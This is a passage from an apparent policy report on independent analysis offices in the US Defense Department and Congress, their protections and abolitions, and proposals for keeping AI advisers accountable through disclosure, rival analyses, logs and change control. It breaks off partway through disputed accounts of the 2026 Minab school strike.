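The services already resemble such advocates, since a convincing case wins them a new ship or aircraft. The Secretary lacks somebody who gains by arguing for less. Enthoven described his office as filling roughly this role, by making sure the Secretary also saw the arguments against buying more. The model assumes that an advocate can hide evidence but not invent it. This is more or less true of a ship's price, but an advocate can invent a body count. The model also assumes that the other side can find its own evidence, which in Vietnam would have required somebody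 else to count the dead.

### Common scenarios and data

If each service assumes a different war, a Secretary can't tell whether their studies reach different results because of the weapons or because of the assumed enemy. Kent proposed that analysts with opposing positions work on a study together. They would first agree on the measures of merit, then on the factors that affect them, and then on the equations that connect the two. Next they would try to agree on the numbers, and if they could not agree on one, they would show the answer for each side's value. Finally, they would try to agree on how to present the results. Enthoven thought the department was well on the way to this by 1968, when the services, the Joint Chiefs and OSD all had access to the same pool of information.

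It did not last, and in the early 2000s the department began a new effort, first called the Analytic Agenda and later Support for Strategic Analysis. OSD's policy staff wrote scenarios for possible wars, the Joint Staff worked out how American forces would fight them, and OSD's analysts and others assembled data on both sides' forces. The services could then test their plans against the same war, which made their studies easier to compare. But each scenario took a lot of detailed work, and many were out of date before the services had finished with them.

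In *Defense Strategy* (2019), GAO reported that the department had not kept these products complete and current, partly because they were cumbersome. It also found that the services rarely tested the main assumptions in their analyses or examined forces very different from those they already planned to have. No joint body or process compared alternatives across the services. The shared scenarios had given the Army no reason to ask whether the Air Force could do part of the Army's job more cheaply, and after the scenarios lapsed it was harder for anyone else to make that comparison.

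Even well-maintained common data can hide shared mistakes, as may have happened when CAPE's cost estimates and the services' moved closer together. Kent's procedure guards against this only if a participant has a reason to doubt an estimate and the means to produce another.

### Rival offices with the same model

When language models arrived, the services at first built competing tools, much as they had once built competing analysis offices. The Air Force's research laboratory opened an experimental chatbot called NIPRGPT in 2024. The Army had a chatbot, CamoGPT, and a workspace from the company Ask Sage, while OSD had tools connected to Advana, its central data platform. News outlets reported in 2025 that the Army had blocked NIPRGPT from its network because of concerns about data security. Security may well have been the only reason, but the block also meant that soldiers would put their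 questions to the Army's tools rather than another service's.

The department then consolidated its AI tools, opening GenAI.mil to all the services in December 2025. The Air Force retired NIPRGPT at about that time. An Army budget office and an OSD analyst can now use the same portal, which ends much of the duplication and gives smaller offices tools as good as anyone's. By George's standard this is progress, because the advocates' resources are more equal. It also makes an office and the office checking it more likely to consult the same model.

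Suppose two offices review a cost estimate that contains a serious error, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. How often both miss it depends on whether they tend to miss the same things. If p is the chance that one office misses the error and r is the correlation between their misses, both miss it with probability

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

| Correlation between the offices' misses | Both miss the error | Second office catches what the first missed |
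|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 (they always miss the same errors) | 20% | 0% |

Each office catches errors equally well in all three rows. At a correlation of 0.5, the department misses three times as many errors as it would if the offices were independent, and at a correlation of 1, the second review it pays for never finds anything new. When two offices agree, the Secretary can't tell from the papers he receives whether they reached the answer separately or made the same mistake. The separate team that now has to rework some of CAPE's questions would have this problem too if it used CAPE's model.

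Two offices using the same model would rarely reach a correlation of 1, because they give it different documents and instructions, and their staffs know different things. Errors that come from the documents, as in the example of the two drones, still show up when the offices compare their papers. Rivalry no longer catches errors that come from the model itself, such as a tendency to underestimate maintenance costs or to find one theme in a law that has three.

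GenAI.mil offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, so rival offices could each choose a different vendor. Using different vendors probably helps, but less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models tended to make the same errors even when they came from different companies, and agencies are most likely to buy those models.

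Faster analysis also makes George's condition about time harder to meet. In 1963 the Navy needed a summer to answer McNamara's questions about the carrier, and he could read the result in an evening. If every office can now produce a quantitative reply in an hour, the Secretary may receive far more arguments than he can judge. He would need an office to summarize them, and that office, or the model it uses, would have the advantage that the services hired their own analysts to remove.

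## Who can punish, abolish or protect an analysis office

Enthoven said that cost-effectiveness in defense has no powerful interest group behind it. Suppose an analyst shows that the Navy doesn't need a $1.5 billion ship. If Congress cancels it, each of 150 million taxpayers saves $10, while the shipyard loses $300,000 of work for each of its 5,000 workers. The company, the union and many of the workers will call their member of Congress, but hardly any taxpayers will.

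The analyst may find allies in a rival program that hopes to get the money, but they'll turn against him when he studies theirs. His only steady protector is the head of the department. Senior officials often cite CAPE's analysis when they choose one weapon over another, so the analysts take some of the blame for those choices. According to Defense One, CAPE drew criticism during President Trump's first term for a proposal to shrink the fleet from 11 aircraft carriers to nine, and again in 2019 over which fighters the Air Force needed.

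### The attempt to abolish CAPE

The House Armed Services Committee had complained about CAPE before the quarrel over amphibious ships. In its 2022 report on the next year's defense bill, the committee wrote that CAPE's role had sometimes "lacked transparency" and that CAPE seldom came to Congress to discuss major budget issues. It asked for a briefing on CAPE's staff, its costs, outside reviews of its work, and its contacts with the two armed services committees over five years. The Office of the Secretary of Defense replied in January 2023 with a report that listed those contacts, among other things. A year later, the Congressional Research Service noted that the department still had not released its report, although a news outlet had published a copy.

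The committee had good reason to complain, because CAPE gives its options to the Secretary in private and Congress receives a budget that omits the rejected ones. Members who had voted for 31 amphibious ships could see that the five-year plan left ships out, but they couldn't see the analysis behind it. The department had reason to complain too, because over about ten years the number of studies that Congress assigned directly to CAPE had grown almost fivefold, while the number of civilian analysts had fallen by 15%.

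On June 12, 2023, the committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, proposed abolishing CAPE in his draft of the defense bill. Bertuca (2023) reported in *House Armed Services Committee proposes axing CAPE over amphib debate* that a senior congressional aide attributed the proposal to frustration over the ships. A Republican aide also told reporters that CAPE slowed weapons purchases and added money or requirements to programs that Congress had already settled.

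The House passed a version that went well beyond the dispute about ships. It would have abolished the director's post and the office, and required the Secretary to give the remaining work to another office and official. It would also have repealed the chapter of law that requires independent cost estimates for major weapons. These changes would have done little for transparency, because the new office would still have worked for the Secretary and Congress would have lost its legal claim to the estimates.

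The Biden administration "strongly" opposed the change. It called CAPE "the backbone of DOD's analytical workforce" and cited the office's record on cost growth, which is weaker evidence than it looks. In a more concrete example, a senior defense official told Defense One that the Marine Corps was planning to buy new Reaper drones when CAPE found that the Air Force had spare ones in crates in a warehouse. Using those saved more than $100 million, according to the official. The story comes from CAPE's own department, but neither service had much reason to look for such a saving.

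CAPE's friends and critics drew different lessons from the same study. In 2018 RAND found that CAPE lacked the people and data to do all the cost work the law required, or to do it rigorously, and recommended a larger staff. Winslow Wheeler, a former Senate aide and GAO evaluator, cited the study in Defense One as proof that CAPE's cost analysis was weak and persistently wrong. He still opposed abolishing the office, but wanted it to have bolder leaders, staff without ties to contractors or to the service they were judging, and the right to send finished work to everyone concerned. If the Pentagon resisted, he suggested moving the work to GAO.

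In December 2023 Congress dropped the proposal to abolish CAPE, along with a Senate statement of support for its cost estimates. It instead passed a milder Senate provision, section 902, which the negotiators described as a way to "begin to address cultural and transparency concerns with the CAPE". Besides requiring the new reports and briefings, section 902 made CAPE responsible for standardizing methods across the department. It also ordered a trial of reviews that use other analytic approaches, and it required the separate team that is supposed to rework some of CAPE's questions. This "competitive analysis cell" is meant to challenge CAPE's methods, assumptions and data. Another section barred CAPE from spending more than half of its operating funds for the year until Congress received an overdue report on missile defense.

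The cell was a sensible response to the possibility that CAPE was wrong, but a weaker response to the complaint that CAPE was secretive, because the cell also belongs to the Secretary. Neither the department nor Congress appears to have published anything the cell produced, and it isn't clear that the department ever set it up. Its work might well be classified, but then the public can't tell whether the cell exists, even though the reform was meant to improve transparency.

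### Analysts who work for Congress

Congress can also hire its own analysts. It created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974, after President Nixon had refused to spend money that Congress had appropriated. Until then, Congress had relied heavily on the President's budget office for estimates, much as the Secretary of Defense had once relied on the military services. The leaders of the two chambers appoint CBO's director, who answers to Congress.

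Two years earlier, Congress had set up an Office of Technology Assessment to explain scientific and technical questions to members. A new Republican majority stopped paying for it in 1995. The stated reason was to save money, as part of House Speaker Newt Gingrich's cuts to congressional spending. Wheeler thinks the office was also closed because it did not share most Republicans' enthusiasm for a national missile defense. He was working in the Senate at about that time and was well placed to hear talk of members' motives, but he offers no document that proves this one. Congress lost a staff that could study a technology before members voted on it, although GAO later took up some of the work.

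CBO soon got into similar trouble. Its analysts estimated that a national missile defense would cost much more than its supporters wanted to admit, and several Republican senators asked for the analysts to be fired. The request went to Pete Domenici, the Republican who chaired the Senate Budget Committee, and he assigned it to Wheeler, then his adviser on national security. Domenici supported missile defense but refused the request because he thought CBO would lose its credibility if members could punish it for an unwelcome estimate. Supporters of missile defense would then have been unable to persuade anyone with a low CBO estimate, because the analysts could have lost their jobs for a high one.

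Domenici's character explains part of the difference between the two offices. Another part is that Congress uses CBO's estimates to check whether bills fit the budget, so if members had abolished CBO, they would have had to replace it. No vote depended on a report from the Office of Technology Assessment.

Analysts outside the Pentagon can also lose their protection, as happened in Wheeler's former division at GAO. The division evaluated the 1991 air war against Iraq and concluded that many expensive aircraft and munitions had performed much worse than claimed. Wheeler recalls that colleagues elsewhere in GAO thought the study must be wrong because Air Force officials had told them it was. GAO's managers fired the division's director, and when her successors supported the same kind of work, the managers abolished the division. Wheeler was part of this quarrel and may be unfair to the managers,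 who could have had other reasons, but nobody outside GAO was responsible for asking about them.

### The Office of Net Assessment and the weapons testers

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment compares American military power with that of other countries, often looking 20 or 30 years ahead. Some members of Congress had long complained that it spent money on outside studies of little value. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to close the office. Its defenders feared losing the only staff with time to think about the distant future. The department said it would rebuild the office to fit the department's strategic priorities, and Hegseth restored it in October with a smaller budget.

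For about seven months, the Secretary lacked a staff whose main job was to question the department's long-term assumptions. Much of the office's work is secret, so outsiders can't judge how much difference that made. Its former staff include a Secretary of the Air Force and the head of a research institute, so it had more influential friends than most analysis offices do. They may have helped to bring it back, but that is only a guess.

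Congress created the weapons-testing office, formally the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, after scandals such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. The military services run most of the tests, and the office oversees them and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the weapons work in realistic conditions.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Defense Department's testing operation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* quotes his complaint about "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Testing takes time, and a soldier at war may prefer an imperfect drone now to a better one in two years. But Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained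 in a letter (Senator Warren's office, 2026) that the department had never given Congress the analysis behind the decision.

According to the letter, the office went from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30. The breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 posts before the cut, so the two counts probably don't cover the same jobs. Both give 30 afterward, and the breakdown shows a rise to 45 by January 2026.

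The office also reduced the number of weapons programs it oversees from 265 to 173. According to GAO's breakdown, it had about three programs for each civilian post before the staff cut and just under four in January 2026. It would have had almost six if it still oversaw all 265, so its workload looks manageable mainly because it dropped 92 programs.

Those averages also don't reflect a loss of expertise. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left staff with programs in fields they didn't know. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when a contract was stopped, because the contractor managed the database. The office lost its senior civilian deputies, whose rank had helped them deal with the generals and admirals in charge of programs. Staff warned GAO that weapons might reach troops with undocumented faults. They had an interest in getting their colleagues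 back, and it may take years to find out whether the warning was right.

Then, on July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. The department called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". According to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, in *Пентагон закрив доступ до звітів про випробування зброї* (2026), the department feared that adversaries would use AI to exploit the reports. That fear has some basis, because a language model can search 25 years of reports for a pattern of weaknesses much faster than a person can. But the reports were already unclassified, and any serious adversary would have saved them. Warren and Norcross thought the department was trying to withhold information the public needs to judge expensive weapons.

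### Which protections held

The offices had different legal protections and answered to different people.

| Office | Who chooses its head | Basis of its duties | Main readers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE | President, with Senate consent | Statute | Secretary, and Congress in part | Survived the House's attempt to abolish it |
| Weapons testing | President, with Senate consent | Statute | Secretary and Congress | Lost most of its civilian posts |
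| Net Assessment | Secretary | Department directive | Secretary | Closed, then returned smaller |
| Technology Assessment | A board of members of Congress | Statute | Congress | Lost its funding |
| CBO | Leaders of Congress | Statute | Congress | Survived |

It was harder for a Secretary to close an office whose duties were set by statute. Hegseth could order the end of Net Assessment, but he could only shrink the testing office. Because CAPE's duties were also in statute, its opponents had to pass a bill through both chambers, which gave the Senate a chance to stop them. A statute offers much less protection against Congress as a whole. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment without repealing the law that created it.

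Hegseth also used the testing office's statute to decide what to cut. He told the office to drop whatever the law did not require, so the duties Congress had meant as a minimum became nearly the limit of its work. The law doesn't expressly require the office to oversee the faster route for buying weapons that Congress created in 2015. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the office was watching only 15 of roughly 110 such programs in February 2026, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more. Some staff feared that the services could choose the faster route to avoid tests.

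Senate confirmation protected the director's post better than the office. According to PolicyRisk, the President must tell Congress why he has removed the testing director, but Hegseth could cut the staff without removing a director. The office may also have no confirmed director to protect it. The official who signed DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) was only performing the director's duties.

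The director's right of direct access to the Secretary did not help either, because the Secretary had ordered the cuts. Congress had added this right in 1994, along with a duty to send Congress an unclassified version of any classified annual report, according to the amendments listed by CustomsMobile. These rules were meant to stop subordinates from keeping bad news from a Secretary who wants to hear it.

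A Secretary can't easily take back a published report once others have copied it, but he can leave the office too few people to write a good one next year. The watchdog group POGO (2026) found that the files of old reports were still on the department's website in mid-August, even though the links had gone, and it put copies on its own site. It argued that the removal appeared to violate federal laws that require an unclassified report and public access to reports for Congress.

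Congress tried to protect the office's budget in the fiscal 2026 defense act, passed in December 2025. Section 904 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director's statutory duties. Warren and Norcross think he hasn't complied, but "enough" is easy to dispute. According to a Senate Armed Services Committee summary, the act also forbids the department to reduce its cyber assessment work for operational testing until the Secretary provides data to support the decision. By January 2026, according to GAO, the cyber program had nine of its original ten posts back, while the land warfare section had five of 19. The cyber posts may have returned for other reasons, but a specific prohibition is easier to enforce than a duty to request enough money.

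Congress often holds back money until a department sends an overdue report, as it did with CAPE in 2023. The administration has begun to challenge this practice, objecting in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2025) to 13 sections of the Senate's defense bill that used such limits. It argued that Congress demands far more reports than it used to, and that withholding the money hampers the Secretary's staff and could be unconstitutional. The complaint about volume is fair, since Congress has kept asking CAPE for studies without adding analysts. But without some penalty, whether a required report gets sent depends largely on the goodwill of the official responsible for it.

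The administration also opposed a new independent commission to review the National Defense Strategy, saying it would consume resources and add little oversight. Yet the department had used the findings of a 2018 commission to argue for more analysts.

### What the newest defense acts change

The fiscal 2026 act ended the Joint Requirements Oversight Council's role in validating each service's requirements for new purchases. The council, a body of senior officers from all the services, now identifies and ranks problems that the services share. A service can therefore define a new weapon with one fewer outside body to satisfy. This may matter little if the council mostly approved what its members wanted, as the Joint Chiefs did in the 1960s.

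The change also affects CAPE. Section 902 requires its director to include a service's estimate of the risks when recommending a departure from a validated requirement. If the council validates fewer requirements, the director will have to do this less often. CAPE may have more freedom to question a service, but it will also be more exposed, because it will more often be the first office outside the service to say no.

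The fiscal 2027 bill has had more trouble passing. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate then failed to bring its own to the floor (POGO, 2026). The House's earlier version, as listed on the legislation-tracking website Bill Sponsor, had a section on the testing office's deputy directors, whose senior posts Hegseth's reorganization had eliminated. A December 2026 text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), adds the "availability of annual reports" to that section's title. The bill, which is not yet law, is named after the chairman who tried to abolish CAPE, so the same legislator can threaten one analysis office and help to restore another.

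Congress has also started to set rules for AI advisers. The 2026 act requires a team to manage, oversee and assess AI models across the department. The House's 2027 bill would go further by requiring metrics and limits for AI in decision-support systems. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) opposes this as an "overly bureaucratic approach" that would slow the fielding of new tools. It also objects that qualities such as the degree of human involvement are hard to define and measure. That's true, and McNamara's analysts would have recognized the problem. But the administration also objects when Congress tries to organize the department. If both objections prevail, the owner of an AI adviser will decide alone how closely to check it.

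### Whom the office should report to

A Secretary has reason to distrust an office that also reports to Congress. He may want to know a program's weaknesses before he defends it, but he won't want a hostile committee to know them too. The testing office's annual report can describe the failures of weapons he is asking Congress to fund. Nothing proves that this is why Hegseth cut the office's staff, but a Secretary can make such cuts even when he can't control what an office tells Congress.

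A Secretary can safely share his doubts with an office that reports only to him, but Congress mostly hears from that office after he has decided, when its job is to defend the decision. McNamara's analysts compared the options and also drafted the memoranda that argued for his choice to the President. It is hard to keep those two jobs separate, and an outsider who reads the argument can't tell how close the comparison was. The House committee had some reason to see CAPE as the Secretary's advocate, even if CAPE gave him honest advice in private.

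Forcing the office to send everything to Congress may not help. Suppose the Secretary is considering whether to request a study of a new bomber. There is a 30% chance that the study will show the bomber to be a mistake, in which case canceling it would save $1 billion. If he alone sees the study, it is worth 0.3 × $1 billion, or $300 million on average. But if Congress sees it too and the bomber is sound, there is a 50% chance that opponents will use the doubts in the study to kill the bomber anyway, which he would count as a $1 billion loss. That risk costs him 0.7 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $350 million on average. The expected loss exceeds the $300 million gain, so he doesn't request the study, and neither he nor Congress learns whether the bomber is a mistake.

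The example assumes that Congress would often misuse the study. If the chance that Congress would cancel a sound bomber were 20%, the expected loss would be $140 million, and the Secretary would still want the study. The example also assumes that he can choose not to ask for one, but the law requires an independent cost estimate for major weapons. He can still disagree with the estimate, and CAPE can still advise him privately on other questions. In 2023 the House voted to repeal that requirement and abolish CAPE.

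## What would keep an AI adviser answerable to everyone it serves

Congress can call CAPE's director to explain an estimate, and a President can fire a director who hides one. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, point out that holding officials to account depends on their caring about penalties, such as a lost promotion or a jail term. These measures don't work on a language model, which has no career to lose, so only the people who set up an AI adviser can answer for its advice. These people are easy to lose track of because one office may write the instructions, another may choose the documents, and the vendor may replace the model.

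Seven questions identify these people, and an outsider can check the answer to each.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Who writes the standing instructions, which the software adds to every conversation? | The current text and the name of the official who approved it |
| Who chooses the documents the model can search? | A list of the collection, and of any requests to add to it that the owner refused |
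| Who keeps the logs? | A sample of records from an office that the owner can't order to delete them |
| Who may rerun a question with other assumptions? | A rerun by someone outside the owner's office |
| Who learns that the model has changed? | Dated notices and a list of the people who received them |
| Who can contest an answer before the decision? | A past objection that reached the decision-maker in the objector's own words |
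| Who can switch the system off? | The written authority, and the record of a time someone used or rehearsed it |

If the answer to all seven questions is the owner alone, the adviser is accountable only to its owner, even if its advice is excellent. McNamara's analysts would have done badly on this test, although the services could contest a draft before he decided.

### What the federal rules cover

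Three memos from the Office of Management and Budget govern AI in federal agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought 2025) covers how agencies use it, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought 2025) covers how they buy it. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought 2025) is meant to keep political bias out of the language models agencies buy. None of the memos applies to national security systems, a legal category that includes weapons and intelligence software but not routine business software such as payroll. They presumably cover some of the Pentagon's office tools but not Maven. The Pentagon is also exempt from the requirement that most agencies publish a list of their AI uses.

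The memo on use sets its strictest rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on such things as people's rights, safety or strategic assets. An agency must test such a system before using it and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. If the system doesn't meet the minimum requirements, the agency must stop using it. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement but must tell OMB within 30 days, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

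Compliance has been poor so far. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings Institution, 2026) counted 445 high-impact AI uses in the agencies' 2025 lists. More than 85% of those already in operation lacked some of the required risk-management information. The deadline for documenting these practices was April 3, 2026, less than two weeks before the report was published, so some agencies may only have been late.

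Agencies can easily keep an AI adviser out of the high-impact category, which is the strictest. Brookings matched about 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 lists and found that agencies had moved 32 of them out of that category. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. An agency can say this of almost any adviser, because someone else always makes the decision. An official who follows a model's recommendation 99 times out of 100 can still call it one input among several. Within the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement classified some uses as not high-impact, while Customs and Border Protection classified similar ones as high-impact.

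### Disclosing the assumptions

Suppose the Secretary's staff ask an AI adviser whether to replace or refurbish 40 old Air Force tankers, which refuel other aircraft in flight. A new tanker costs $150 million. Refurbishing an old one costs $60 million, plus $8 million a year in extra maintenance. The adviser assumes the Air Force will need the tankers for ten years. A refurbished one then costs $140 million in all, so the adviser recommends refurbishment. But if the Air Force needs them for more than eleven and a quarter years, new tankers are cheaper. At 15 years, for example, a refurbished tanker costs $180 million.

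A disclosure rule would require the staff to tell the Secretary which plausible change in the numbers would reverse the recommendation. This would extend Kent's practice of showing the answer that each side's number produced. The software would first attach its standing instructions, the documents it retrieved and the model version. The staff would then list the numbers the answer depends on, with a plausible range for each, and the software would rerun the question several times, changing one number at a time. The staff would report any change that reversed the recommendation at the top of the memo.

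A computer can run many versions of a question quickly, but staff have limited time to review the answers. With six assumptions and three values for each, changing one at a time takes 13 versions, while trying every combination takes 729. Most offices would choose the 13 and miss cases where two small changes matter only together. For example, refurbishment is still the cheaper option if the Air Force needs the tankers for 11 years ($148 million), or if the extra maintenance costs $8.5 million a year for ten years ($145 million). If both happen, refurbishment costs $153.5 million and is no longer the cheaper option.

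An owner can also defeat the rule by testing ten harmless assumptions and leaving out the one that matters. Other agencies therefore need the right to add assumptions to the list of those to be tested.

Current rules require some disclosure from the vendor but little from the agency that buys the model. Vought's memo on bias requires agencies to ask vendors for their acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and known risks, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. An agency may also ask for the vendor's standing instructions, content filters and bias test results, but it doesn't have to. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. But the memo doesn't require an agency to disclose the instructions it adds to a model it has bought. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

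### Letting the affected agency answer

The Air Force may know things about its tankers that the Secretary's staff left out. McNamara let the services comment on his staff's drafts, and section 902 now requires some of CAPE's recommendations to include a service's estimate of the risks. With an AI adviser, the Air Force could do more than comment.

Before the Secretary sees the recommendation, the Air Force would receive the question, instructions, documents and answer. It would have five working days to add documents and rerun the question on the same system. If it added a plan to fly the tankers for 15 years, the adviser would recommend new ones. The Secretary would then receive both answers and a page written by the Air Force, and could see that the dispute is about how long the country will need the tankers. The adviser's owner must not use the model to summarize the objection, because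 the owner would then control how the Secretary hears the other side, much as McNamara's staff did when they marked up the services' comments.

This takes about a week and some of the Secretary's time. The likely problem is volume, since a service can use a language model to write a 40-page objection in minutes and might object to everything. Limiting each objection to one page and one changed assumption would help. The services could also agree not to object to one another's programs, as the Joint Chiefs did in the 1960s, and no rule can force them to disagree.

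No federal memo gives one agency this right against another. Vought's memo on AI use gives individuals a human review and a chance to appeal decisions made with high-impact AI, where appropriate. That helps a veteran whose claim the government denies, but not an agency such as the Air Force. The closest equivalent is the internal review of a high-impact system, because the reviewer's comments must reach the official who accepts the risk. But the reviewer works for the same agency and comments on the system in general, not on a particular recommendation.

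### Asking a different model and team

Independent cost estimates exist because a sponsor's own figure isn't enough. Under a similar rule for AI advice, a second team would answer the same question about the tankers. It would use a model from a different vendor, write its own instructions for it and choose its own documents. Both teams would submit their answers before either saw the other's.

If the answers differ, the teams can find out why by testing all eight combinations of documents, instructions and model, taking each from either team. If all four combinations with the first team's documents favor refurbishment and all four with the second team's favor new tankers, the documents explain the difference. If the answer depends on the model, the Secretary knows to distrust both answers until someone works out the numbers by hand.

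The main cost is the second team, which might be $60,000 for a few weeks' work. Refurbishing all 40 tankers would waste $1.2 billion if the Air Force needs them for 15 years, so the second team is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of that mistake by one in 20,000. A second team would not be worth paying for when an agency buys office furniture, so the rule should cover only purchases above a set size. An owner could then split a large purchase into several small ones to avoid the rule. The second team may also miss the first team's errors, because different models tend to make some of the same mistakes and both teams may rely on the same faulty database.

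Existing rules require tests of AI products, but testing a product is different from getting a second answer to a particular question. Vought's purchasing memo says that when an agency evaluates a product independently, it must use its own test data, which the vendor should not be able to see. This prevents the vendor from training its model to pass the test. A good score shows that a model usually works, but not whether its answer about the tankers was right.

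Agencies have found even this kind of testing difficult. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four agencies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy a tool that helps communities plan for disasters, because a new contract would have taken too long, and then found that it couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the purchase. Maven's early contracts had no well-defined requirements, so officials couldn't hold vendors to the weekly deliveries they needed. The officials added requirements to later contracts. All the contracts GAO analyzed dated from February 2025 or earlier, before the purchasing memo, so they show why the memo was necessary but not whether it works.

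Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon relies heavily on vendors' own test results. In the latest public comparison, from 2024, Maven identified 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. The 2026 defense act ordered a protected environment for testing AI, a team to evaluate models and a committee to oversee them. Kane and Chaudhry report that by August 2026 the department had set up none of the three, though every deadline had passed. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, but the department could easily disprove a false claim that it had missed the deadlines.

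### Opening the records to auditors and Congress

An auditor reviewing a decision two years later needs to know what officials asked the AI adviser and what it answered. GAO already examines agencies' records for Congress, but records of these exchanges may not exist unless someone designs the software to keep them.

The software would record every question connected with a decision, along with the time, the office asking, the model's version, the instructions, the documents and the answer. An official would later add what the department decided. The department's inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct, would hold a copy that the system's owner can't alter. Auditors would choose which records to examine and could rerun the questions. Members of the relevant committees, and staff with the right clearances, could request records after the decision.

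Such a log would be expensive to protect, because it would show a foreign spy what the department was worried about. Officials might also avoid the log by asking sensitive questions aloud or on a private phone. Auditors could look for signs of this, such as a major decision with no logged questions before it, but an official who really worked without the adviser would leave the same gap.

So far, governments have mostly published lists of systems instead of opening records. Canada released a federal register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all 409 entries. The entries give each system's purpose, users, developer and capabilities, but seldom explain how the agency trains staff to use it or what staff should do when it is wrong. About a quarter don't specify what data the system uses. One border security tool ranks possible matches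 for travelers' names using 28 collections of personal data, yet its entry gives almost no information about how officers review the matches.

The register may also omit important systems. Chinook, a tool that immigration officials use to process visa applications, doesn't appear under that name, although lawyers and scholars have criticized it for years. Canada requires agencies to assess the effects of automated decisions and publish the results, but an earlier study that Das and colleagues cite found public assessments for only 4% of 303 tools. Das and colleagues studied the register, not the offices that use the systems, so some of the training missing from the register may exist, but citizens and members of parliament can't tell from reading it.

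American agencies often don't keep the records that an auditor would need. GAO found that none of the four agencies it reviewed required staff to record what they had learned from buying AI. FEMA officials noticed that a model for assessing storm damage from the air confused different types of dwelling. They told the vendor but didn't record the problem, and the agency renewed the service for another year. FEMA also couldn't share the model's results with state governments, because its contract didn't give it the right to. All four agencies agreed to change their policies.

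The agencies are supposed to put such lessons in a shared online collection, but Vought's purchasing memo restricts access to it to the executive branch. The memo also forbids contracts that stop an agency from disclosing a vendor's test results "internally", but it doesn't forbid contracts that keep those results from Congress.

### Sharing control of changes

McNamara's force plan changed only when he or his deputy signed the revision. But a vendor can replace the model behind an AI adviser overnight, and the adviser's owner can rewrite its standing instructions even faster.

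To check how a new version changes the system's advice, the department would keep 200 old questions with the answers the current version gave. Because the current version's answers vary, rerunning it might change the recommendation on ten of them. If a new version changed 24, the staff would read those 24 and explain the differences. The owner, the services and the inspector general would see the results before the new version went into use. Any of them could delay it for up to two weeks by giving a written reason, after which a named official would decide. Urgent security repairs would go in at once, and the others would hear about them the same day. The contract would also require the vendor to keep the old version available so that auditors could rerun past questions.

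Reviewing updates delays them, possibly leaving a worse model in use for longer than necessary. After a few uneventful updates, the reviewers may stop reading the results and approve everything. The owner may also split a large change to the model's instructions into many small ones that each look harmless.

Current rules mostly leave this to the agency. Vought's purchasing memo encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards, or that the vendor restore the old one if it doesn't, but only to consider requiring advance notice of new features. GAO found a case that shows why notice matters. When the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, bought software for tracking maintenance, the vendor included a chatbot the agency had never asked for.

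The Pentagon is trying to adopt new versions faster, and its AI strategy requires it to put the most advanced models into use within 30 days of release. A memorandum that President Trump signed on June 5, 2026 repeats that goal and calls for AI that is reliable and controllable. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it doesn't name an office to check for these qualities. Thirty days could be enough to run 200 questions and read the differences in the answers, but only if someone is assigned to do it.

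### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

American forces were using both Maven and Claude that day. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and rank the first day's roughly 1,000 targets. That doesn't establish that either system put the school on the list, ranked it, or described it to the officer who approved the strike.

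The people involved give different accounts:

- President Trump at first publicly blamed Iran.
- Officials who took part in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter, summarizes their account under a headline that makes AI the single cause.
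- Palantir, which builds Maven, said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).
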